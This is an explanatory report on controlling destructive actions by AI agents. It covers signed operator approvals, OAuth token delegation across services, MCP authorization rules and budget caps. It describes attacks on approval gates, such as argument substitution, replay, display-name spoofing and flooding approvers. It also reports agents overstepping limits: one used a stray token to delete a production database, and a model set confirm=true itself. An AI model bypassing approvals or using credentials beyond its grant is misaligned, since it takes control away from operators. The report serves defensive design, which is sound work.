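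Someone who reads every request carefully may lose protection by switching to automated review. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

Some regular users of auto mode add their own safeguards for risky actions. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro keep auto mode on but use fixed rules to ban the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. A fixed rule suits an action that should never run, because it blocks the action without relying on a model's judgment.

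Claude Code users can also combine the two kinds of review with an ask rule, which makes Claude Code ask them to confirm certain commands and leaves the rest to the classifier. The rule matches the command's text, so a rule for `git push` misses `git -C project push`, which runs the same command in another folder. For these cases, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that can inspect the whole command before it runs.

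## Signed approvals from an operator

A confirmation usually stays inside the harness, so the service that carries out the action receives only a request and a token. With a signed approval, the service also receives a record of who approved the action and exactly what they approved, and it can refuse any request that doesn't match.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a number that a device calculates from a message and a secret called a private key. The device creates a matching public key, which its owner can hand out freely. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature came from the private key, but can't use it to make new signatures. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails.

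In practice, the device signs a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the message does. For a record $m$, the device computes

$$h = H(m), \qquad s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, h)$$

The service receives $m$ and $s$, computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that $s$ belongs to it.

Both sides have to write the record in the same format, because moving a field or adding a space changes the hash. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports a possible mismatch in Microsoft's published design for approving agent actions. Three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different hash in a checker written in another programming language. Such a mismatch blocks a valid approval but doesn't let a wrong one through.

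Some systems give the approver and the service one shared secret instead of a pair of keys. The service can still detect changes to a record, but it could also have written the record itself. An outside auditor could not tell whether the approver or the service approved the deletion.

### Why a click or a chat message proves little

A "yes" in a chat window doesn't specify which action it approves, so if the agent has asked two questions, the harness may match the answer to the wrong one. A click on "approve" has the same weakness if the harness records only that someone approved something during the run.

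Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten toolkits for building agents handle the pause for approval. In eight approval steps, they could measure whether the toolkit ran the action that was approved. In four of those eight, someone could change the action after approval and the toolkit would run the changed version. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. In five approval steps, one approval worked twice if someone resumed the agent from an earlier saved state.

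The researchers judge that none of the toolkits produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. The toolkits store the approval as an ordinary flag, so any program that can write to that storage, possibly including the agent's own, can set the flag.

The security of chat approvals also depends on who can write in the chat. Kodathala and colleagues describe a security exercise in which an outsider changed their Discord display name to that of the agent's owner. The agent then deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

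They conclude that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce it, and only if it covers exactly the action that runs. Similarly, European payment rules already require the code that confirms an online payment to match the amount and the payee, and a change to either invalidates the code.

### What the operator signs

Tying an approval to one exact action is called binding. Suppose the booking company has moved its production database to a larger disk and wants an agent to delete the old volume. The company's rules refuse to delete any production database, but a signed approval can make an exception for this volume without weakening the rule for the others. The record could look like this:

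| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete volume | Use for another command |
| Exact target | `vol-old` | Deletion of another volume |
| Environment | Production | Confusion with staging |
| Hash of the arguments | Fingerprint of the full request | A change to any other detail, such as the undo period |
| Expected state | Detached, last written to on 1 October | Deletion after someone starts using the volume again |
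| Approver | The operations lead's key | Approval by someone without authority |
| Receiving service | The company's cloud host | Use at another service |
| Expiry | 14:20 today | Use after the approver has forgotten about it |
| Single-use number | A long random number | A second use |

The expected state is the easiest field to overlook. In a UT Austin teaching example, an agent needs approval to publish a makeup quiz. The approval names the student, gives the opening and closing times, and contains a hash of the questions. Its expected state is that the quiz is still unpublished and nobody has attempted it, and the approval is invalid otherwise.

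### One deletion from proposal to receipt

1. Proposal: at 14:02 the agent asks a gateway to delete `vol-old`. The gateway is a program on a separate machine through which all such requests pass. It looks up the volume, fills in the record and keeps the exact request.
2. Display: the gateway sends the record to the operations lead's phone. The page shows the target, the environment and the last write, all from the cloud host's own data. Any explanation from the agent appears separately, marked as unverified.
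3. Signing: the lead reads the page and unlocks the key with a fingerprint. The phone signs the hash at 14:05 and returns the signature to the gateway.
4. Checks: the gateway sends the stored request and the approval to the cloud host. The host checks the signature and the approver's authority, then the receiving service and expiry, then the action and target. Finally it looks up the volume's present state and checks that nobody has used the number before.
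5. Receipt: the host marks the number as used, deletes the volume and records the result next to the approval. Anyone with the lead's public key can later check what that key approved.

The next table changes one thing at a time. The host stops at the first check that fails.

| Check | Original request | Agent names the live volume | Request arrives at 14:31 | Someone reattaches `vol-old` at 14:10 |
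|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and approver | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Receiving service and expiry | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Action, target, environment and hash | Pass | Fail | – | Pass |
| State of the volume | Pass | – | – | Fail |
| Single-use number | Pass | – | – | – |

If the agent also edits the approval so that it names the live volume, the signature check fails instead.

In the last column, the agent does nothing wrong. An engineer might have reattached the old volume to recover a missing booking, while the request is still exactly what was approved. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent. A call's effect can also change because a name now points to another resource or a query that matched 312 rows now matches more.

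The expected state should contain only what matters to the decision. An exact row count for a busy table would be out of date within seconds, so the deletion would need a new signature, and an approver who has to sign the same deletion repeatedly will probably stop reading it. A condition such as "no more than 312 rows, all cancelled before 2024" allows harmless changes but still blocks a larger deletion.

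Someone could also reattach the volume just after the state check, so the host has to lock the volume or do the check and the deletion as one operation. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that checks the exact action against a trusted snapshot of the receiving service, uses up the permission, and then runs the action. If the system crashes partway, the worst result is that the approver has to sign again. If the gate ran the action before using up the permission, a crash could let the request run twice. Repeating a request is harmless if it names a specific volume, but repeating "delete the oldest backup" would remove a second backup.

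### Five designs and their evidence

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway of this kind, called Agent Step-Up. Four other designs bind different things:

- Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, protect agents that use a web browser. The browser reads the real recipient and amount from the form, shows them outside the web page, and compares them again as the form leaves.
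- Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, does the same for coding agents. A program outside the agent decodes the shell command, describes it to the user and ties the approval to the command's hash.
- Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, store each approval in a ledger that only accepts additions. Before the final action, an adapter checks that the approved item is unchanged, that the same policy version applies, and that the agent's steps passed through the required approval.
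- Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, has a person sign a list of permitted and forbidden actions before the agent starts.

| Design | What the approval binds | Approver's signature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodathala and colleagues | Every argument of one call | Yes, from a phone | No substitution or replay succeeded in scripted trials |
| Irshad and colleagues | Recipient and amount | No | Attack success fell from 78% to 0% with a simulated approver |
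| Weng | Hash of one command | No | 10.0% of abusive commands passed as harmless |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Approved item, policy version and path | No, a trusted ledger instead | Correct verdicts on 999 invented plans |
| Nelson | Permitted actions, period, agent's instructions and optionally the model | Yes | A specification with open-source code |

None of the five is a standard. Three are research prototypes, and Bindschaedler and colleagues tested theirs only on recorded data and invented plans. Nelson's is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. The draft expires on 15 December 2026. Nelson's company, Authproof, offers a hosted service based on it.

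#### Substitution and replay

Kodathala and colleagues tested four attacks that take effect after a person has approved an action. The attacker swaps the arguments, reuses an old approval, extends a standing permission to a new recipient, or redirects a file path. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the run or session, but none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. They expected this, because an approval bound to one action can't authorise a different one.

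They also used Tamarin, a program that looks for flaws in security protocols, to prove that each approval can trigger at most one action, and only one that the person's device signed. The proof covers the protocol's design, so it would not reveal a programming mistake in the gateway.

One of Irshad and colleagues' tests used a web page that showed the right payee during approval, then substituted another as the form was sent. An ordinary confirmation let the payment to the wrong payee through, but their second comparison stopped it.

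#### Honest displays

Binding doesn't help if the person approves the wrong action. Irshad and colleagues found that an ordinary confirmation, with a summary taken from the web page, reduced attack success only from 78 to 72 percent. Their own card reduced it to zero, and 78 percent of legitimate tasks still finished, compared with 80 percent without any gate. But their simulated approver refused everything the card marked as high risk, so the zero shows that the card flagged the attacks they tried. A tired person might still approve some of them.

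In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a second recipient. Fifteen language models acting as automated reviewers all approved the email when they read the agent's description of it, but all refused when they read a card built from the actual request. Across 23 attacks, the card raised the share the models caught from 30 to 98 percent.

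The models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests when judging from the card, and none when judging from the agent's description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and the rate would have been about 2 percent without those cases. A real card could also lead an approver to refuse harmless requests if it shows details that the approver doesn't recognise.

Shell commands are much harder to display truthfully. Weng tested his program on 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary Unix tools, and it treated 10.0 percent of them as harmless. It also marked 87.0 percent of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect, so a developer would have to approve most commands by hand. The program missed the abuses because it relies on a list of trusted tools, and shortening that list would produce even more approval requests. Like a Command Gate, signed approvals therefore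 suit a narrow command such as volume deletion better than a coding agent's shell.

#### Reusing an approval

An approver could save time by letting one decision cover several actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 271,035 recorded human decisions to estimate how many reviews this would save. Reusing a decision only when the circumstances matched exactly would have avoided 0.9 percent of code reviews. For translations, they also tested letting short, apparently low-risk passages skip review. The original reviewer had made a different decision on about 63 percent of the extra passages this exempted, usually by editing the text. Some of those edits may have been unimportant, but the result suggests that a rule based on broad categories is a poor substitute for a fresh approval.

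Nelson's receipt is even broader, since one signature can cover everything an agent does in a session. If the agent needs to take an action that isn't on the receipt's list, it can ask for a small extra receipt for that action. The main receipt suits routine work, but if it allowed the agent to delete old production volumes, the agent would still have to decide which volumes are old.

The receipt also contains a hash of the agent's instructions, so nobody can change them unnoticed after the signature. It can include a fingerprint of the model's name and version, its system prompt and its settings. If the provider updates the model behind the same name, execution stops by default until a person approves again. If the agent's developer switches to another named model, the receipt is no longer valid. This would include a budget-triggered switch to a cheaper model.

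Nelson makes the agent responsible for checking the receipt before each action, but an agent that can call the service directly could skip that step. The detailed pseudocode also appears to check only the operation against the permitted list, although each entry names a resource too. If a developer built it that way, permission to delete a staging volume could also allow the agent to delete a production one.

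### Where the signing key lives

The agent must not be able to use the private key, or it could approve its own requests. A key in a file on the developer's laptop is no safer than the Railway token that Crane's agent found. Encrypting the file helps little if the agent can run the program that unlocks it.

Agent Step-Up keeps the key on the approver's phone as a passkey, a key that a device uses only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A small hardware key works similarly. Some phones copy passkeys to the owner's other devices, which may include the laptop where the agent runs, so a company may prefer keys that can't leave the device. Nelson recommends storing keys in secure hardware but doesn't require it.

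Registering the key needs protection too. If an approver has not yet registered a key, an agent could register its own under that person's name and then sign any approval. Kodathala and colleagues prevent this with a one-time registration code that the approver receives through another channel.

As with a Command Gate, the agent must not hold the cloud host's token, so Bindschaedler and colleagues give the token only to the adapter that checks approvals. An agent that finds a stray token could still bypass the adapter, unless the host checks signatures itself. The host would then refuse any deletion without a signed approval, and this check would have stopped the PocketOS deletion.

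### Approval by two people

For the most damaging deletions, a company can require two signatures on the same record. The host then checks that both are valid and come from different people on its list of approvers. This prevents a thief with one unlocked phone, or a single careless or dishonest employee, from approving such a deletion alone.

If each approver independently catches a share $d$ of bad requests, two of them catch

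$$1 - (1-d)^2$$

With $d = 0.6$, roughly the rate among the participants in Yan's study who approved every action, this gives 84 percent. The real gain will be smaller if the second person signs because a colleague already has. Hiding the first decision until both have answered would help, and so would choosing people with different knowledge, such as an engineer and someone from the team that uses the data.

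Requiring two people also makes it harder to get an answer. If each person is available 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, both are available 81 percent of the time. With three possible approvers, at least two are available about 97 percent of the time, so requiring any two of the three is more practical.

Bindschaedler and colleagues list approval by several people as an open problem. Their design allows one decision-maker per approval, and they note that a larger group raises questions about independence, conflicts of interest and what happens when someone doesn't respond.

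### Withdrawing an approval or a key

An approver may notice a mistake just after signing, so the host needs a list of withdrawn approvals and must check it before running anything. Nelson puts this check ahead of all the others. His draft lets a checker without a network connection skip it, unless the signer has marked the receipt as requiring an online check. Any receipt that permits deleting production data should carry that mark.

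Being able to withdraw an approval matters more for a receipt that covers a whole night's work than for the volume in the example, where the approval expires after fifteen minutes.

If an approver loses their phone or leaves the company, the host must stop accepting that person's key, but it should keep the public key so that auditors can check old receipts. The time on each receipt must come from a source the approver can't change. Otherwise, someone with the lost phone could sign an approval and date it before the loss. Nelson uses an independent timestamp service.

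### Emergency access

Most emergencies that arise when no approver can be reached don't require deleting anything. If a company finds at 3 a.m. that a volume with customers' data is open to the internet, an engineer can cut off access to it and leave the deletion until morning. If a disk is full, the engineer can add storage in the meantime.

For the rare remaining cases, companies often keep a "break-glass" credential, which gives a person emergency access and triggers an alarm when used. For signed approvals, this could be a hardware key in a safe. The host would accept the key for one hour, notify every approver, and still wait the usual time before permanently erasing anything. The next working day, someone who wasn't involved would compare the receipts with the stated reason and replace the key. If people need the key every month, the normal approval process is probably too slow.

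Only a person should be able to use this route. Nelson rules out any setting, environment variable or command option that overrides a failed check. This is sensible for agents because a model may set such an option itself, as DeepSeek's model did with `confirm=true`. The emergency key should therefore produce another valid signature, and nobody should be able to switch the checks off.

### What a signature doesn't prove

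A valid signature proves only that someone with access to the operations lead's key approved a particular record, not that the lead read it, understood it or made a good decision. Weng excludes people's understanding from his guarantee, and Kodathala and colleagues tested no human approvers. How carefully people read approval requests matters as much for signed approvals as for ordinary confirmation prompts.

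The page that requests the signature can also show the wrong action. The lead has to rely on that page because a phone's passkey signs the hash without showing what it stands for. An attacker who takes over the gateway could display `vol-old` and submit a hash for the live volume. The receipt would then be valid, although the lead never saw the real request.

An accurate approval page can still mislead if it includes the agent's explanation. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who always believed the agent's text. With false explanations, 54 percent of attacks succeeded even though the page also showed the real action. Removing the explanation cut this to 5 percent. The language models in their other test weren't affected in this way. Until someone tests this on people, though, leaving the explanation out of the first view is the safer choice.

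An agent that keeps asking can also wear down an approver. Agent Step-Up allows one waiting request per session and blocks further requests after three refusals. In simulations, flooding the approver with requests still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time. Hossain and colleagues warn that permitted actions can complete a forbidden workflow. Signed approvals have the same problem, because a signature on one deletion doesn't cover the steps that led to it.

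### Whether the protection is worth the delay

In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the approval, excluding network delays. Finding the approver and waiting for an answer account for nearly all of the delay.

For most deletions, waiting overnight is cheap. At the storage price used earlier, keeping a 500-gigabyte volume until the morning costs less than a dollar. If the deletion has to happen at night, the lead can sign the approval in the evening and give it a later expiry. The state check will block the deletion if someone starts using the volume again.

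A standing permission would avoid repeated signatures, but it magnifies the effect of a mistaken approval. In Agent Step-Up, the approver can allow up to a fixed number of similar actions, as long as the recipient and any file paths stay the same. This reduced one attack's success rate from 20 percent to zero with a fairly attentive simulated approver. With a careless one, the success rate rose from 30 to 70 percent, because one bad approval covered several later actions.

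Losing a key can stop all approved deletions until the company registers a new one. Each approver should therefore keep a spare in a safe place. Replacing a key needs strong checks, such as signatures from two other approvers, because anyone who can register a new key can approve deletions with it.

Suppose the booking company deletes ten production volumes a month, and each approval takes five minutes of someone's time at $100 an hour. The approvals cost about $1,000 a year. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that an agent or a thief misuses a token and causes a $200,000 loss, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. Ignoring the cost of building and maintaining the system, signed approvals pay for themselves if they prevent at least half of that expected loss. A company with more valuable data has more reason to require them.

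The same process would be wasteful for a team that creates and deletes 200 test databases a day, because scripts can recreate the data. At five minutes each, the approvals would cost more than $600,000 a year.

A small company may get most of the benefit from an accurate confirmation page and a bound request, without the phone. In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted attacks, a trusted page on the agent's own machine did as well as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of the standing permission. But none of the attacks tampered with that machine's display. The phone is worth the extra trouble if the agent, or an attacker who has taken it over, could control the screen, or if the company may later have to prove to someone else who approved a deletion.

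## Commands sent from one service to another

The approval for deleting `vol-old` went directly from the gateway to the cloud host, but many commands pass through other services first. For example, an agent in a help-desk program sends the billing service a request to close an account, and the billing service sends the storage service a command to delete the customer's record. That command carries a valid credential from billing, but it doesn't show that an agent started the process, which employee the agent was working for, or whether that employee wanted anything deleted.

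A cross-service command is one that an agent working in one service causes another service to carry out. For example, an agent may have no rights in the storage service but still be able to delete any customer's record there by asking the billing service, which has that right.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in billing's position a confused deputy. Someone else's request, whether a trick or an honest mistake, leads it to use its own authority in a way its owner never intended.

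The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer. Hardy describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own folder, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same folder. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

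The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to tell the operating system which one to use. The engineers added a way to choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody can pass on a capability they don't have.

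In the help-desk example, a planted instruction or a mistake could lead the agent to name customer 7351 instead of 7315. Billing would then use its own key to delete the wrong record. The main remedy is to send the requester's authority along with the request, so that billing can use that authority instead of its own.

### A token for one service only

Many web services control access with OAuth, a family of standards in which an authorization server issues tokens and other services accept them. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. If several services trust the same authorization server, a token meant for the billing service may also work at the payroll service, and anyone who breaks into billing can try the token at payroll.

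Resource indicators, an OAuth standard from 2020, let the caller name the service it wants to use when it requests a token. The authorization server writes that name into the token, and every other service should reject the token. A service that never reads the name will accept it anyway. Resource indicators would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent used the stray token at Railway, where it was meant to work.

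### Recording the user and the agent

A billing service that receives a token valid only at billing needs a different token to call storage. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a service can trade one token for another at the authorization server. The new token can name only the user, which is called impersonation, or both the user and the agent, which is called delegation. Under impersonation, storage can't distinguish an employee from an agent working for her.

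Descope's *OAuth Token Exchange* explains that the request determines which form applies. If billing sends only the user's token, that is impersonation. If it adds a second token identifying the party acting for the user, the authorization server can issue a token that names both the user and that party. The original token can also list who may exchange it.

In a longer chain, each new token can nest the earlier actors inside the latest one. Under the standard, services base their decisions on the user and the latest actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A storage service could therefore log that a deletion began with an agent, but refusing the deletion for that reason would go beyond the standard.

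### Rights that only shrink

A handover should never add rights. If $R_k$ is the set of actions that the token permits after $k$ handovers, then

$$R_0 \supseteq R_1 \supseteq R_2 \supseteq \cdots$$

If the first token covers only customer 7315, no later token can permit the deletion of customer 7351. The company has to enforce this limit at the authorization server, because token exchange lets billing request narrower rights but the server decides which rights to grant.

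Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, build the rule into the token. The issuer computes a code $s_0$ from a secret key and the token's identifier. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction $c_i$, such as "customer 7315 only", by computing

$$s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

and passing on only the newest code. HMAC is a hash that also takes a key, and here the previous code serves as the key. Removing a restriction would require that previous code, which the next holder never receives and can't work out. A service that has the original secret recomputes the chain and checks every restriction. Billing can narrow a macaroon without contacting the authorization server.

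Many OAuth permissions are too coarse to limit a token to one record. A permission such as `records:delete` covers every customer. Rich authorization requests, a 2023 standard, add a structured description, so a token can specify the deletion of one record in one place. But the authorization server must then determine whether one description is narrower than another, and the standard leaves that comparison to each service's designers.

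### Short lifetimes

In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argued that agents commonly hold broad credentials that never expire and don't require permission for individual actions. A token that expires after a few minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in a file a month later, but it doesn't prevent a fast mistake. Railway deleted PocketOS's volume in nine seconds, well within the life of any practical token.

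### A fresh approval for destructive commands

Even if every token in the chain is correct, the deletion can be a mistake, because the employee may have named the wrong customer. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from a company that sells authorization software, argues that a token's permissions aren't enough to decide whether a particular call should run now. The company would benefit from that conclusion, but the wrong-customer case supports it. Storage should therefore also require a new approval from the operator for destructive commands.

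The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has a standard called CIBA for approving requests on a separate device. The service that needs approval contacts the authorization server, which sends a request to the person's phone. The phone and the service's own screen can show the same short message, so the person knows which request they are answering. After the person approves, the service collects a token.

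The authorization server signs that token, so storage has to trust that the server got an answer from a person. A company that wants the operator's own signature can attach a bound approval record like the one for `vol-old`. SpruceID, a digital-identity company, recommends that a request for extra rights make sense on its own. The operator may read it hours later, without the agent's conversation at hand.

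### One deletion across three services

Suppose Dana, a support worker, has an open ticket for customer 7315, who is leaving and wants their data erased. She tells the agent to close the account and delete the record. All three services trust the same authorization server.

1. The help-desk program requests a token for the customer on the ticket and attaches it to the agent's call to billing. The agent doesn't choose the customer. If it could, it might request a token for customer 7351, and every later token would be valid for the wrong person.
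2. Billing closes the account, then exchanges the token for one that works at storage and permits only the deletion.
3. Billing sends the delete command. Storage accepts the token but refuses the command, because every deletion in production needs an operator's signature and this request has none.
4. Billing sends the refused action for approval. The operator's phone shows the record, taken from storage's own data, and the chain of Dana, the agent and billing. The operator signs.
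5. The second token has expired by now, so billing exchanges the first one again. It repeats the command with the new token and the signed approval, and storage deletes the record.

| | Agent to billing | Billing to storage, first attempt | Billing to storage, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at | Billing | Storage | Storage |
| User | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Acting for her | Support agent | Billing, after the support agent | Billing, after the support agent |
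| Rights | Close account 7315 and delete its record | Delete record 7315 | Delete record 7315 |
| Lifetime | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Operator's signature | Not required | Missing | Valid for record 7315 |
| Result | Account closed | Refused | Record deleted |

If a planted instruction makes the agent ask for customer 7351, billing rejects the request because the first token doesn't cover that customer. If the agent sends the first token straight to storage, the request fails because the token works only at billing. If billing falls back on its old unrestricted key, storage still rejects the unsigned deletion, as long as the signature rule applies to every credential. But if Dana opened the wrong ticket, all the tokens are valid for the wrong customer, and only the operator can notice the mistake.

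### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026. Under its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass a token it receives on to another service. To call another service, the server needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. In the example, billing would break the rule by forwarding the agent's token to storage.

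Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes three risks of passing tokens on to another service. A client can get around limits that the server would have applied. The second service's logs can show the wrong source. If several services accept the same token, someone who breaks into one can use that token at the others.

But the new token doesn't have to name the user. A billing server that calls storage with its own full-access token follows the rule and is still a confused deputy. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) criticized the previous version of the specification for forbidding passthrough but leaving each developer to work out delegation. The July rule on calls to other services still requires only a separate token.

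According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, and the specification covers only servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that communicates directly with a program on the same machine should instead take its credentials from the environment, where an agent with shell access may be able to read them.

An agent's permissions can grow during a session. When a token lacks a permission, the server should refuse the call and list the permissions the call requires. The client should then request a new token that combines the old and new permissions, so that it keeps the access it needs for other work. After one legitimate deletion, the agent may therefore keep the right to delete until the token expires. A separate token for each deletion would prevent this.

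The final July version of the Model Context Protocol keeps the release candidate's way of asking the user a question during a call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Supabase, a database host, plans to use it before queries that would delete data. The answer comes back through the client without a signature, so it is an ordinary confirmation. In a chain of services, the billing service would have to pass the storage service's question back to the agent's harness, which would have to show it to Dana. Requests now also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block `delete_record` without reading the rest of the message, although the header doesn't show which record would be deleted.

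### How far companies and standards bodies have got

Token exchange and resource indicators have been published standards since 2020, but their use with agents is inconsistent. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports without giving figures that many MCP developers still omit both parts of the single-service rule: naming the service in the token request and checking that name when the token arrives. Naming the service has been mandatory since June 2025.

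Official work is at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation's group on AI and identity published a white paper in October 2025. In its March 2026 comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) called identity infrastructure a critical and underexamined part of agent security.

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is considering a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list OAuth and MCP among the candidates in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Much of their paper consists of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie its identity to the person who approves, and how to limit its rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The project would start with agents inside a company, where the company controls both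 ends of the exchange, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so commands that pass from one business to another may not be covered at first.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of those responses and still invited comments.

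NIST asked separately about agent security in general. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that established security practices still apply but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that a large group of respondents want each agent to have its own verifiable credential and limited rights that can be withdrawn at machine speed.

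*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one way to record the user, the client program and the acting agent as separate parties. McGuinness argues that current standards represent the actor inconsistently, which forces companies to rely on private conventions. A storage service might then be unable to read the delegation chain in a token from another company's system. The proposal was made in April at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind OAuth, but it is an individual draft with no official standing and expires on 1 November 2026.

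### Round trips, old keys and scattered rules

Without these controls, Dana's deletion takes two exchanges of messages, one between the agent and billing and one between billing and storage. With them it takes eight:

- one to get the first token
- one for the agent's call to billing
- two for token exchanges
- two for the attempts at storage
- two to request and collect the approval

Assuming each takes 50 milliseconds, the total is 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1, a negligible difference compared with the wait for the operator. If the billing service is configured with the rule and requests approval first, it avoids the refused attempt and one token exchange.

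The delay matters more for routine reads. An agent that looks up 200 customers in an hour needs six tokens if each covers all customers for ten minutes, but 200 if each covers only one customer. A company can reasonably use the broader tokens for reads and single-record tokens for deletions, though a stolen read token then exposes more data.

Many older services accept only one broad key and can't process a user's name or a restriction to one record. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complained that even official MCP servers couldn't follow the protocol's own advice, because the protocol had no standard way to log in to the service behind them. A company can put an adapter in front of an old service, as with a Command Gate. The adapter holds the broad key and checks a narrower token before each call. It then becomes the deputy, and a mistake in its checks exposes everything the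 key gives access to.

The rules are also hard to keep consistent. At Tymshare, the conditions for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy found that each new permission opened holes in secure programs, and each new restriction broke working ones. With three services, the rules are in three places and can conflict. For example, billing might let support staff erase a customer at once, while storage keeps records for 90 days in case of a dispute.

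A shared policy service can give all three the same rules, but each check then requires another round trip, and if the services fail closed, a policy service outage stops all of them. SpruceID suggests distributing policies as signed files that each service can check for itself. The services can then keep working during an outage, but one with an old copy may keep applying an outdated rule. When rules conflict, the strictest one governs any command that has to pass every check. Erring on the side of strictness is right for a deletion, but it can leave Dana's customer with a closed account and a record that someone has to remove by hand.

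## Budget caps that switch the agent to a cheaper model

An agent that follows every rule can still run up a large bill, because every call to its model costs money. When spending reaches a budget cap, the software that tracks it can stop the agent or switch it to a cheaper model.

### How spending is metered

Vendors charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The harness sends the whole conversation again with every call, so a long run pays for the same text many times. To reduce this cost, vendors store the part of the conversation that the model has already processed and charge less to read it again. The cost of a run is then

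$$\sum_{\text{calls}} \left( n_{\text{new}} P_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{stored}} P_{\text{stored}} + n_{\text{out}} P_{\text{out}} \right)$$

where each $n$ is a number of tokens and each $P$ is a price per token.

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $5 per million tokens for new text that Anthropic stores for five minutes, $0.20 for stored text and $20 for output. A call that reads 100,000 stored tokens (2 cents) and 2,000 new ones (1 cent) and writes 1,000 (2 cents) therefore costs 5 cents.

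The bill depends just as much on the number of calls. Microsoft, which built a cost-control system called TokenOps, calculates that number by multiplying the steps each sub-agent takes in a row by the number of sub-agents working in parallel. Five sub-agents that each take 60 steps make 300 calls, which cost $15 at 5 cents each.

Many companies count spending at a model gateway, a program that forwards their requests to the vendors. Every request carries a key, so spending is easiest to count by key. But an engineer with three keys then has three budgets. *Budgets, Rate Limits*, a part of the manual for the open-source gateway LiteLLM, explains how to set one cap across all of a user's keys. If a key belongs to a team, LiteLLM applies the team's and the team member's limits but ignores the key owner's personal budget.

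Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a gateway that can split a budget by any label an application attaches to its requests, such as the agent's name. Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges that the gateway does not verify these labels, so, as with caps on deletions, the agent must not choose its own. In June, Cloudflare was testing budgets tied to a verified login instead.

Microsoft argues that budgets should apply to each run, because a monthly total for an API key doesn't show which run overspent, and by then the run is over. Microsoft's comparison of existing tools lists LiteLLM's budgets as covering projects and users, but LiteLLM also offers caps for a single agent session. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* gives an example with a limit of 25 calls and $5. The session counters expire after an hour by default, so an overnight run may get a new allowance unless the operator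 extends that period.

### Warn, slow down, downshift or stop

A metering system can respond to a threshold in four ways:

- Warn: the agent keeps running. For example, Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes a gateway that adds a warning to its responses once spending passes a set level. This helps only if the harness or a person acts on the warning.
- Slow down: the agent makes fewer calls per minute. At 5 cents a call, ten calls a minute cost $30 an hour and two calls a minute cost $6. The agent keeps its model, but the work takes five times as long.
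- Downshift: the agent works at its usual pace on a cheaper model, which may do the work less well.
- Stop: the system refuses further calls until the budget resets or someone raises it.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing agents down under steady heavy use and stopping a single session if it runs away. It also recommends checking limits before each call and outside the agent's control loop.

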